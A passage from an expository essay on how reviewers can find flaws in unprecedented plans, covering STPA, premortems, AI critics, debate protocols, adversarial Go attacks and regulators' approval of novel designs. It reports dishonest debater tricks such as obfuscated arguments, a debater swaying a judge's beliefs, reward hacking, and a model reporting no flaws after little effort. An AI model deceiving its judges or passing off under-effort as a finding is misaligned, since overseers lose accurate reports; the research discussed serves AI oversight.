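In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) used STPA to help check the ethics of an AI system that shortlists job applicants. The losses in an STPA can include non-physical ones, such as a loss of fairness or reputation. The control structure can also reveal missing feedback. For example, a recruiter who sees only the shortlist gets no feedback about good applicants whom the system left out, so a bias against them could continue for years. But people already know a lot about how hiring can be unfair, so this is a much easier case than a plan without precedent.

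Software can also do some of the analyst's work. Thomas's programs generate the tables of situations and detect conflicts in them. Koivisto found an ordinary spreadsheet cumbersome for tracking the links between hazards, commands and scenarios, and suggested a tool that would generate questions for the analyst at each step. A language model could also draft the losses, the control structure and the scenarios from a written plan.

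In the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google's engineers describe STPA as a human-driven process that prompts critical questions about what a system is for and what could be lost. Google trains its software developers to start analyzing their own systems, and an STPA expert then joins them.

Drafts from a language model would be most useful where a bad suggestion does little harm. If the model proposes 50 extra scenarios for the water network and 45 are nonsense, an engineer loses an afternoon and may find five real problems. It would be riskier to let the model draw the control structure and assume it is complete. A model that had also made the plan could easily repeat its mistake about the age of the tank readings.

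## Premortems, in which reviewers assume the plan has failed

An STPA is only as complete as the diagram it starts from. Reviewers need much less for a *premortem*. They hear the plan, assume it has already failed, and write down why. People can imagine things that have never happened, so a premortem might reveal failures that are in no catalogue, and reviewers don't have to find a similar past plan. Whether premortems can replace records of past failures depends on where the imagined failures come from and how many of them could actually happen.

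### Klein's procedure

The usual procedure comes from the psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*.

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
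5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary critique, the leader asks what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader asks what did go wrong.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group, whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, added practical rules in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). It recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Participants write in silence for up to 20 minutes, stopping when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. Researchers have also used premortems with AI forecasters. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), for example, the model has to imagine that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong.

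### Why it might work

Klein offers two explanations. The first is *prospective hindsight*, imagining that a future event has already happened. Reviewers can answer "probably nothing" when asked what might go wrong, but they have to give a cause if they are told that the plan has already failed. *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) describes a 1973 experiment in which people wrote an itinerary for a professor's six-week trip to Europe. Those told that he had taken the trip gave much more detail than those told that he would take it.

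The other explanation is that a premortem makes criticism the task, so people who stay silent are failing to do what the leader asked. Otherwise, people often keep their doubts to themselves when a project is starting and their colleagues are enthusiastic. Patty McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein showed the audience the agenda and asked for comments. She had noticed oddities in the order of events, but neither she nor anyone else spoke up.

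Klein's own examples support the second explanation better than the first. In one, a team was working on software for planning military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other example, a senior executive pointed out that a research project would not have its business case ready in time for a company review. In both cases someone in the room already knew about the problem, and the premortem got them to mention it. That is very useful, since people had also known about the danger at Three Mile Island. But when a plan is unprecedented, there may be nobody who already knows about its problems.

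Reviewers might also keep quiet because they assume a superhuman planner has already considered their concerns. The three engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows design similarly deferred to Moisseiff. A premortem could help because everyone has to accept for 20 minutes that the planner got something wrong. This is a guess, since none of the experiments described below used a plan made by AI.

### The 30 percent figure

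According to Klein, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many later writers have repeated the figure, but its meaning has changed. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of clinics that help people stop smoking, describes it as a 30 percent gain in accuracy. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* describes it as a 30 percent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which would mean being wrong 70 percent of the time.

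Collins reports in *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, that Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could be excellent or useless.

Even on the generous assumption that 30 percent more reasons means a 30 percent better chance of catching a flaw, the effect would not change a reviewer's position much. In the earlier example, a review catches three flaws in ten, which leaves a 23 percent chance of a flaw when it finds nothing. The catch rate would rise to 39 percent, and the chance of a remaining flaw would fall to 21 percent.

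Rollier and Turner did look at quality, although they asked people to explain an imagined success. Their 64 participants, who had 20 years of business experience on average, each wrote two strategic plans. For one they looked ahead, and for the other they looked back on a future in which the company had done well. They wrote 15.0 planning statements looking back and 13.5 looking ahead, an increase of 11 percent. Two retired planning executives then rated the plans on 18 questions and found no significant difference on any of them. The average score per statement didn't differ either. (The two executives agreed with each other only weakly, so they could have missed a small improvement.)

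### Lower confidence

The best-supported effect of premortems is to make people less sure of a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu pandemic, using one of five methods. Collins reports that the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did.

In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared premortems with promortems, in which people imagine that the plan has succeeded. They gave 53 students a plan that required everyone at their university to change their email password within five days because of a possible security breach. One group did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely, another did a promortem, and a third did an unrelated task. The premortem group lost the most confidence (p = 0.024), and the effect was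 large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The promortem group did not differ from the group that did the unrelated task.

A second experiment by Keysor and colleagues, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups. Someone working alone has no colleagues to offend, so the premortem probably doesn't lower confidence by giving people permission to dissent. But 43 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

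*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments, with 2,345 people recruited online. Of these, 937 predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. People who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did no more than the others to improve their results.

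These people were explaining their own failures, and outside reviewers have less reason to protect themselves. But if the water company's managers held a premortem on their own scheme, they could easily list droughts and changes in electricity prices and leave out how they themselves would run the network.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and we can't tell from the students' ratings whether the lockdown plan or the password plan would have worked. There are also quicker ways to lower confidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Reviewers can therefore become less overconfident without learning anything about the plan they are reviewing.

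Confidence can also return. After the students in the pandemic experiment proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Fixing the flaws people have thought of makes a plan safer, but it doesn't address the flaws they missed.

A premortem may also give reviewers false confidence in a plan, and this risk may be greater when the plan is unprecedented. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. How listing thoughts affected their confidence depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind, as well as on what the thoughts were. Reviewers with nothing to compare a plan to may struggle to think of reasons it would fail, and they could mistake that struggle for a sign that the plan is sound.

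### Longer lists

There is reasonable evidence that premortems produce more reasons a plan might fail, though it depends on the alternative. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with asking people for the worst-case scenario. This is a harder test than a comparison with a list of pros and cons, because people asked for the worst case are also thinking about bad outcomes. In one experiment, with 72 people, they found no significant difference in the number of reasons. In another, 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more.

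The largest record of premortems on real projects comes from the Savannah River Site, a former nuclear weapons plant in South Carolina. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 premortems there, an average of 32 each, and a session took about three hours. Project teams later searched for risks again, one activity at a time. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74 percent) came from the premortems and 112 from the later reviews.

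EFCOG concludes that premortems capture most risks, but the premortem always came first, so it was credited with all the obvious ones. The 112 risks found later were about as likely to be serious as those the premortems found. EFCOG suggests that the later reviewers may have found them because they knew more about the project by then, or because they used guide lists of typical risks. If the lists were the reason, the premortems missed serious risks that records could have supplied. EFCOG did not check either set of risks against what later went wrong.

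Practitioners' accounts have the same gap. An Atlantic Council article describes a team that reviewed military strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. Over a couple of dozen reviews, the team learned something new from every premortem. This is encouraging, although nobody counted the problems that the team missed.

### Predicting a real failure

Only one of these experiments compared the reasons people gave with a failure that had actually happened. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* tested whether premortems help people identify "black swans", risks that are unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. According to Collins, Gallop put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. They had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had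 previously used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a historical case in which the original planners had missed some important risks.

Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they more often identified the risks that the original planners had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem can find real flaws. The plan is also relevant here because it combined a new part with an old design.

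However, the experiment covered one plan and only about 20 teams. The comparison teams used ordinary brainstorming, so the experiment didn't compare premortems with STPA or HAZOP. The failure had also already happened, so an engineer who had read about it could have remembered it during the premortem instead of imagining it.

In one experiment, teams drawn from about 50 army cadets planned and carried out six timed field exercises, using a short premortem before half of them. *Premortem light* reports that with the premortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, without taking longer overall. The exercises were new to the cadets, but anybody could see roughly what might go wrong, whereas reviewers of a plan for a regional water network have much less information about how it might fail.

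### A premortem on the water network

Suppose the water company's reviewers hold a premortem on the storage plan. The leader tells them that three years have passed and the company has abandoned the plan after a disastrous summer. Their list of reasons for the failure might look like this.

| Why the scheme failed | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| The control room showed valves as closed when they had only received the signal to close | Three Mile Island |
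| Frequent changes in pressure cracked old mains across the region | Aloha Flight 243 |
| After each year without trouble, managers cut the emergency reserve a little further | Challenger and Columbia |
| A meter under-reported one town's water use, so the scheduler sent it too little | Google's computing-capacity outage |
| Electricity prices changed and the scheme lost money | Ordinary experience of projects |
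| Tanks stood full while the scheduler waited for high prices, and the chlorine in the water faded | Water chemistry |
| Experienced operators left, and nobody could run the stations by hand | Ordinary experience of automation |
| A large fire broke out when the tanks were at their lowest | No particular case |
| Factories noticed that water pressure followed electricity prices and installed their own tanks, so the demand forecasts stopped working | No particular case |
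| The electricity contract fined the company for refusing to run its turbines, so operators ran them when reserves were low | No particular case |

The first four reasons come from known accidents, none of which happened in a water network. A failure catalogue for pumping stations would have no entry for an airliner's fuselage. Reviewers can use accidents from any field they know about, which is an advantage over a catalogue and a good reason to invite people from outside the industry.

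The last three are specific enough to check, though they do not come from any particular accident. For example, if a fire breaks out when a tank has fallen to its three-hour reserve of 1,500 cubic metres, and fire crews draw 250 cubic metres an hour on top of the town's usual 500, the reserve lasts two hours. The company could then decide whether three hours' normal supply is enough.

The list also leaves out the six-hour-old tank readings from the STPA example. Another group might have thought of them, but no step in the procedure would have prompted them to.

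### Imagining by recombining

A serious objection to using imagination in place of records is that a premortem may be just another way of consulting the past. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people imagine future events by recombining details from memory. Prospective hindsight may even work because it draws on memory. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, whom Rollier and Turner cite, thought that people find an event easier to explain when they treat it as finished, partly because it then reminds them of similar past events.

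The water-network list seems to support this. Fires, factories, contracts and electricity prices are all familiar, and a reviewer could have remembered every part of even the last three reasons. But the combinations are new, and the reviewers are missing them because the plan puts known parts together in a way nobody has tried.

A real premortem on a new system gave similar results. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022) describes how Bettin, Steelman and colleagues reviewed their design for a service that would lend tablets through rural libraries, so that people who had never used a computer could reach a tutor by video. In about an hour and a half, the six of them listed 30 ways it could fail and 33 possible solutions. Most of the failures were ordinary, such as a lost charger or a dropped connection. One was that a borrower would return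 the tablet through the library's drop box, which is safe for books, and it would be crushed. Neither the tablet nor the drop box would have looked dangerous by itself.

Bettin and colleagues think that standard lists of software risks may miss those specific to a project without well-established precedents, and that a premortem can find them. Fifteen of their solutions were new to everyone on the team. They add that a premortem is not guaranteed to find everything, and that for dangerous systems it should only supplement more deliberate methods. They suggest combining it with lists of known risks. *PreFlect* (2026), which has an AI agent look for errors in its own plan before acting, also relies on a list of error types.

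One of recombination's two limits is that people tend to imagine typical events. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) reports four experiments in which people relied more on scripts and stereotypes when they imagined the future than when they remembered the past. So reviewers are likely to list the usual ways projects fail, and may need prompting to think of others. Asking each person for one more reason after they run out might help, although nobody seems to have tested this on real plans.

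The more important limit is that people can't recombine what they have never learned. Before the Moerdijk explosion, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. In a premortem, the engineers might have written "an unexpected chemical reaction", but they could have written that about any chemical plant, and they would have had no reason to suspect this particular reaction. Reviewers would have the same problem with a plan that relied on science only the planner understood.

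Imagination would probably have been more useful at Tacoma Narrows. In a premortem in 1938, the leader would have told the three engineers that the bridge had fallen and asked them why. They could no longer have dismissed its narrowness, and one of them might have thought of the wind, and then of the Wheeling bridge. But the premortem would then have worked by reminding them of a precedent their profession had forgotten.

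## Using AI systems to search a plan for flaws

People in a premortem can recombine only what they have learned, and a superhuman planner may rely on knowledge they lack. Some researchers therefore propose that reviewers use AI systems as capable as the planner. One system writes the plan, others search it for flaws, and people judge only the flaws those systems report. A reviewer who would never have thought of the burst water main could still confirm it in a simulation once an AI critic had named pump 3 and valve 7. Reviewers will find it harder to know what to conclude when the critics find nothing.

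### Critics and debaters

A critic model reads a plan and lists possible flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes critics trained to find errors in computer code. But a critic can be mistaken, and the reviewer may not be able to tell. For example, a reviewer who knows little about hydraulics may not be able to judge an objection to the hydraulics in a plan.

Debate adds a reply from the other side. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue about an answer, a person decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. Each debater tries to narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A critic says that a function returns a wrong value, and the programmer traces the calculation to show that it doesn't.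 The critic then disputes one step, which uses a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version, which the judge can check by looking up the version number.

A debate about the water network could go the same way. The critic says a tank will run dry one evening, and the planner answers that the scheduler knows the tank's level. The critic replies that the reading can be six hours old, and the judge can check this claim in the sensor's settings.

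Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power could in theory settle questions far too large to work through alone. If one step in a million-step argument is wrong, the critic can point to the half that contains the mistake, then to the half of that half, and reach a single step after 20 rounds. The proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic could always identify the correct half.

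### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters don't always know, as Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, and fixed several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know where the debate has gone since. (Reviewers could question saved copies of an AI planner in the same way.)

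They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller ones but that nobody could factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

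A planner could produce such an argument without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it argues that the water network is safe because the pressure stays within the limit at each of 60 stations in every hour of the week, which makes 10,080 claims. The critic notices that the planner's energy totals don't add up, so at least one claim must be false, but it can't tell which. If only one is false, a judge who checks 100 claims at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

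Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, so that a critic could search all of it for flaws. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

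### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol, the planner's side is the *prover* and the critic is the *estimator*. The critic only has to give sensible probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
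4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge.
5. In each round the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict the previous one in the direction the prover named. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten more subclaims, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover gains very little from a flaw it can't locate itself.

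The estimator could attack a sound argument in the same way, by doubting every part of it slightly. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

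An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. An honest estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good plans. But the estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training an AI than for reviewing one plan. The limit on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which the team has since corrected.

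### What a debate can establish about the absence of a flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. The critic can either show that the planner's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the planner loses, or draw one subclaim at random for further debate. The critic sets the odds of the draw so that it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. Over d levels, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance, and about 190 runs give a 95 percent chance. If each claim split into 99 subclaims, checking everything at the third level would mean judging 970,299 of them.

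The claim that a plan has no serious flaw is the hardest kind for such a debate, because one false part makes the whole claim false. For a claim that all n parts are sound, ρ equals n. The water network has 1,770 pairs of stations, so if only one pair is dangerous, a random draw has a 1 in 1,770 chance of finding it, and reviewers might as well check every pair. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on the human judge's answers to questions, with no other information about how the judge decides.

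A critic that knows where the flaw is can point to it. When the critic doesn't know, which is when reviewers most want reassurance, a debate can show with fairly little effort that a robust plan is safe, but it can't do the same for a delicate plan.

Designers can sometimes make the plan itself more robust. Suppose every town keeps its supply as long as any 40 of the 60 stations work, so the supply fails only if at least 21 stations fail together. If the judge can tell which stations would fail, checking ten at random would find at least one of them about 99 percent of the time, even if all 21 fail for the same reason. Slack therefore makes a plan easier to verify, as well as safer in the way Perrow and Leveson describe.

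All these results assume that the judge's last decision is correct. Before the Moerdijk explosion, a judge would have ruled that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so the wrong side would have won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still influence what else the judge comes to believe.

The evidence on how well judges decide is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that took expertise to judge. Debate helped the people correct themselves but did not help weaker AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds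 that training with debate makes models less likely to earn reward without doing the task properly, but it leaves to future work the tasks that no program can score, which include most questions about a plan.

### An attack that experts had missed

The best recent evidence that AI can find unfamiliar flaws comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Its designers included specialists from Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before AI helped uncover a weakness in it.

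In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one. Claude found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of attacking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers intended.

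Two copies of the model worked on the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to use it. Copies of a model therefore don't always miss the same things, so running a critic several times can help.

Anthropic's second result shows that a report of no flaws can mislead. Another researcher asked Claude to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In the first runs, Claude reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. After more encouragement, Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have mistaken Claude's lack of effort for evidence that the cipher was strong.

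The two results took very different amounts of work to confirm. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by choosing a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. For the smallest version of HAWK, this is expected to take 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The AES attack needs far too much data to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the mathematics, although Claude had needed only a week to find the attack.

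### Beating a superhuman player

A critic may not need to be as capable as the planner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attackers used less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though they lost to human amateurs.

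The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that amateurs can easily learn to avoid. This suggests that AI systems can help find flaws in a superhuman planner's plans, which might include blunders no competent person would make.

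Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each one.

| Defence | Result against earlier attackers | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practise positions taken from known attacks | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Train through nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost up to 90% of games |
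| Use a different type of neural network | Not trained against them | Still lost to ring attacks |

The defended programs did better when they searched longer before each move. But even when it examined up to 65,536 possibilities per move, the program with nine rounds of training lost 42 percent of games to the last attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

Reviewers could easily make a similar mistake with a plan. Suppose a critic finds five flaws, the planner fixes them, and the same critic then finds nothing. The five flaws may have been examples of a more general weakness that the plan still has. Having a new critic, trained or instructed to attack the revised plan, look for flaws would be a better test.

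### When nobody can keep score

You can test a key by trying it, and a game of Go has a winner. The attackers in Go could also play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked and learn from each result. A real-world plan often can't be tested this way, so a critic can't practise on it and a judge can't easily settle whether an alleged flaw is real.

Reviewers of the water network could build a partial test from the hazards in their STPA. An attacking AI would win whenever it found a combination of weather, electricity prices and demand that emptied a tank or pushed a main over its pressure limit in the simulator. It could try millions of combinations and might well find the problem with the old readings, if the simulator included the delay. For a new system of taxes and benefits, people would disagree even about what counted as a win.

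### False alarms

Without an automatic test, people have to check each reported flaw themselves, so the number of false reports matters. Recent tools have begun to automate STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one in which an ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, so that none is skipped. A language model fills the slots, and an engineer judges the results.

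*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measured the trade-off between missed items and false ones when models carry out an STPA from a document. Repeating the request raised the share of correct items that the models found to about 92 percent, but each repeat also added false items and lowered the share of the list that was correct. Having the models check each item several times removed some of the false ones.

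The 92 percent figure comes from a task that involved deriving everything that follows from one document. A hazard that the document left out would not count as missed, so the figure does not measure how many unknown dangers would be caught. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI-run premortems or for AI critiques of real plans.

Even an accurate critic can produce mostly false alarms when real flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of the water network's 1,770 pairs of stations interact dangerously. A critic that flags 92 percent of the dangerous pairs and 5 percent of the safe ones would produce about 93 alarms, of which 4 or 5 would be real. Engineers could investigate 93 alarms in a few weeks. With thousands, they would probably start dismissing alarms, much as the nuclear regulator overlooked Michelson's memo among its other reports.

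### Five critics who miss the same thing

More critics should catch more flaws, but the benefit depends on whether they miss different ones. Suppose five critics each catch 70 percent of flaws, independently of each other. The probability that all five miss a given flaw is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent. But suppose instead that none of them can detect 10 percent of the flaws. Together they will then miss at least 10 percent, about 40 times as many. Adding fifty more critics with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

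In the earlier example, three schemes in ten contained a serious flaw. If one such critic finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is about 11 percent. If five critics find nothing, the chance is 0.1 percent if they are independent, but about 4 percent if they share the blind spot. The four extra critics are worth having, but a reviewer who assumed they were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 40.

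AI models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another or best explains it. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If the same ratio applied to critics who each catch 70 percent of flaws, nine of them would miss about 7 percent, whereas nine independent critics would miss 0.002 percent. This is only a rough guide, since judging short statements is much simpler than searching a plan.

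Critics from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which suggests that variety helps. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models shared more errors. If this trend continues, critics good enough to examine a superhuman plan could be the ones most likely to share the planner's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem of correlated evidence in AI research.

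Reviewers would probably gain more from critics that work in different ways. A simulator, a trial at six stations and an engineer from another industry are each likely to miss different flaws than a language model would. Reviewers could also plant known flaws in a copy of the plan and see which ones every critic misses. This would reveal some shared blind spots, but only for flaws that someone could think of.

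### Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla

Wentworth objects to using one powerful AI to check another. He compares it to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Tokyo. The city's researchers may have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of, but the mayor still shouldn't expect the plan to work. Something unexpected will go wrong, and nobody will be able to correct it, because people rely on the AI critic to notice problems they can't see themselves.

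Many readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, data centres keep several copies of each file, and error-correcting codes repair damaged data. Wentworth answered that these methods rest on a very well understood theory of information, and that he would be much more optimistic if AI oversight had anything comparable. The figures on shared errors support his answer, since extra copies protect a file only if they don't all fail together.

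Another reader argued that weaker parties often do well when stronger ones compete for their approval, as voters do when politicians face rivals. On this view, adding an AI critic doesn't create a second danger, and leaving it out gives one AI all the power. Wentworth doubted that people would have enough influence over such a contest to matter.

The analogy fits AIs that act in the world better than critics that only write reports. If a critic of the water network plan raises a false alarm, the company loses some time, and if it finds a real flaw, the engineers can confirm it without trusting the critic. The danger Wentworth describes arises when the critics find nothing and the company responds by skipping the trial at six stations or cutting the emergency reserve. If the company keeps both, it can still recover from many of the flaws that the critics missed. His objection is hard to answer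 for a plan that allows no trial and no recovery, because the company would then depend much more on the critics not having missed anything.

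## How regulators approve designs that no existing rule covers

If AI critics find no flaw in a plan, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead with it. Regulators have long made such decisions about aircraft, medical devices and buildings that their existing rules did not cover. They usually set new requirements for the design and make the proposer prove that it meets them. If the proof is too weak, they don't approve the design, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. A regulator can therefore block a flawed design without finding the flaw, but somebody must still choose the right requirements and recognise a bad proof.

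### Special conditions for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of airliner under standard rules. If a "novel or unusual design feature" makes those rules inadequate, the agency writes *special conditions*, extra rules for that aircraft that must provide the same level of safety as the standard ones. The Boeing 787 needed them on 14 subjects, including its lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) and a later investigation by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), show how the process went for the batteries.

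1. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it meant to use lithium-ion batteries, which no large airliner had carried as permanent, rechargeable equipment.
2. The FAA compared its battery rules with what people knew about lithium-ion cells, and set out the gaps in an issue paper in March 2006.
3. In April 2007 it published nine proposed conditions and invited comments. Only the pilots' union replied, and the FAA changed nothing as a result.
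4. The final conditions took effect in November 2007.
5. Boeing and its suppliers carried out the tests and analyses in a certification plan that the FAA had approved. FAA engineers, or Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA, checked the results.
6. The FAA approved the aircraft in August 2011.

Several of the conditions state an outcome and leave the method to the designer. The second, for example, requires a design that prevents "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which engineers call thermal runaway. The sixth requires protection against the most heat a battery could give off if it or any one of its cells short-circuited.

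Lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, but the FAA drew heavily on precedent to write these rules. It had tightened its battery rules in 1977 and 1978 after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in small aeroplanes. Makers of mobile phones and electric cars had reported trouble with overcharging and flammable liquid in lithium-ion cells. The FAA had also written similar conditions for the Airbus A380 a year earlier.

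Special conditions are also routine. The 2007 set was number 359 in its series, and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for another kind of lithium battery, on the Boeing 757, was number 889. So regulators have a lot of practice with new features on otherwise familiar aircraft. But each set deals with one feature, and the 787's 14 subjects form 91 pairs. Boeing was left to find any interactions between them through its own safety assessments. In a superhuman planner's proposal, interactions between new features might be the main danger.

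### Medical devices with no predecessor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets many medical devices onto the market because they are substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale. A device without a predicate automatically falls into class III, the highest-risk class, and normally needs a much more demanding approval. New devices with only low or moderate risk can avoid this through the De Novo route. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* and the underlying regulation, the eCFR's *De Novo Classification* (2021), set out the steps.

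1. The manufacturer searches for similar devices, lists the nearest ones and explains how its own differs.
2. It lists the probable risks to health that it knows about or reasonably should know about, with a remedy for each.
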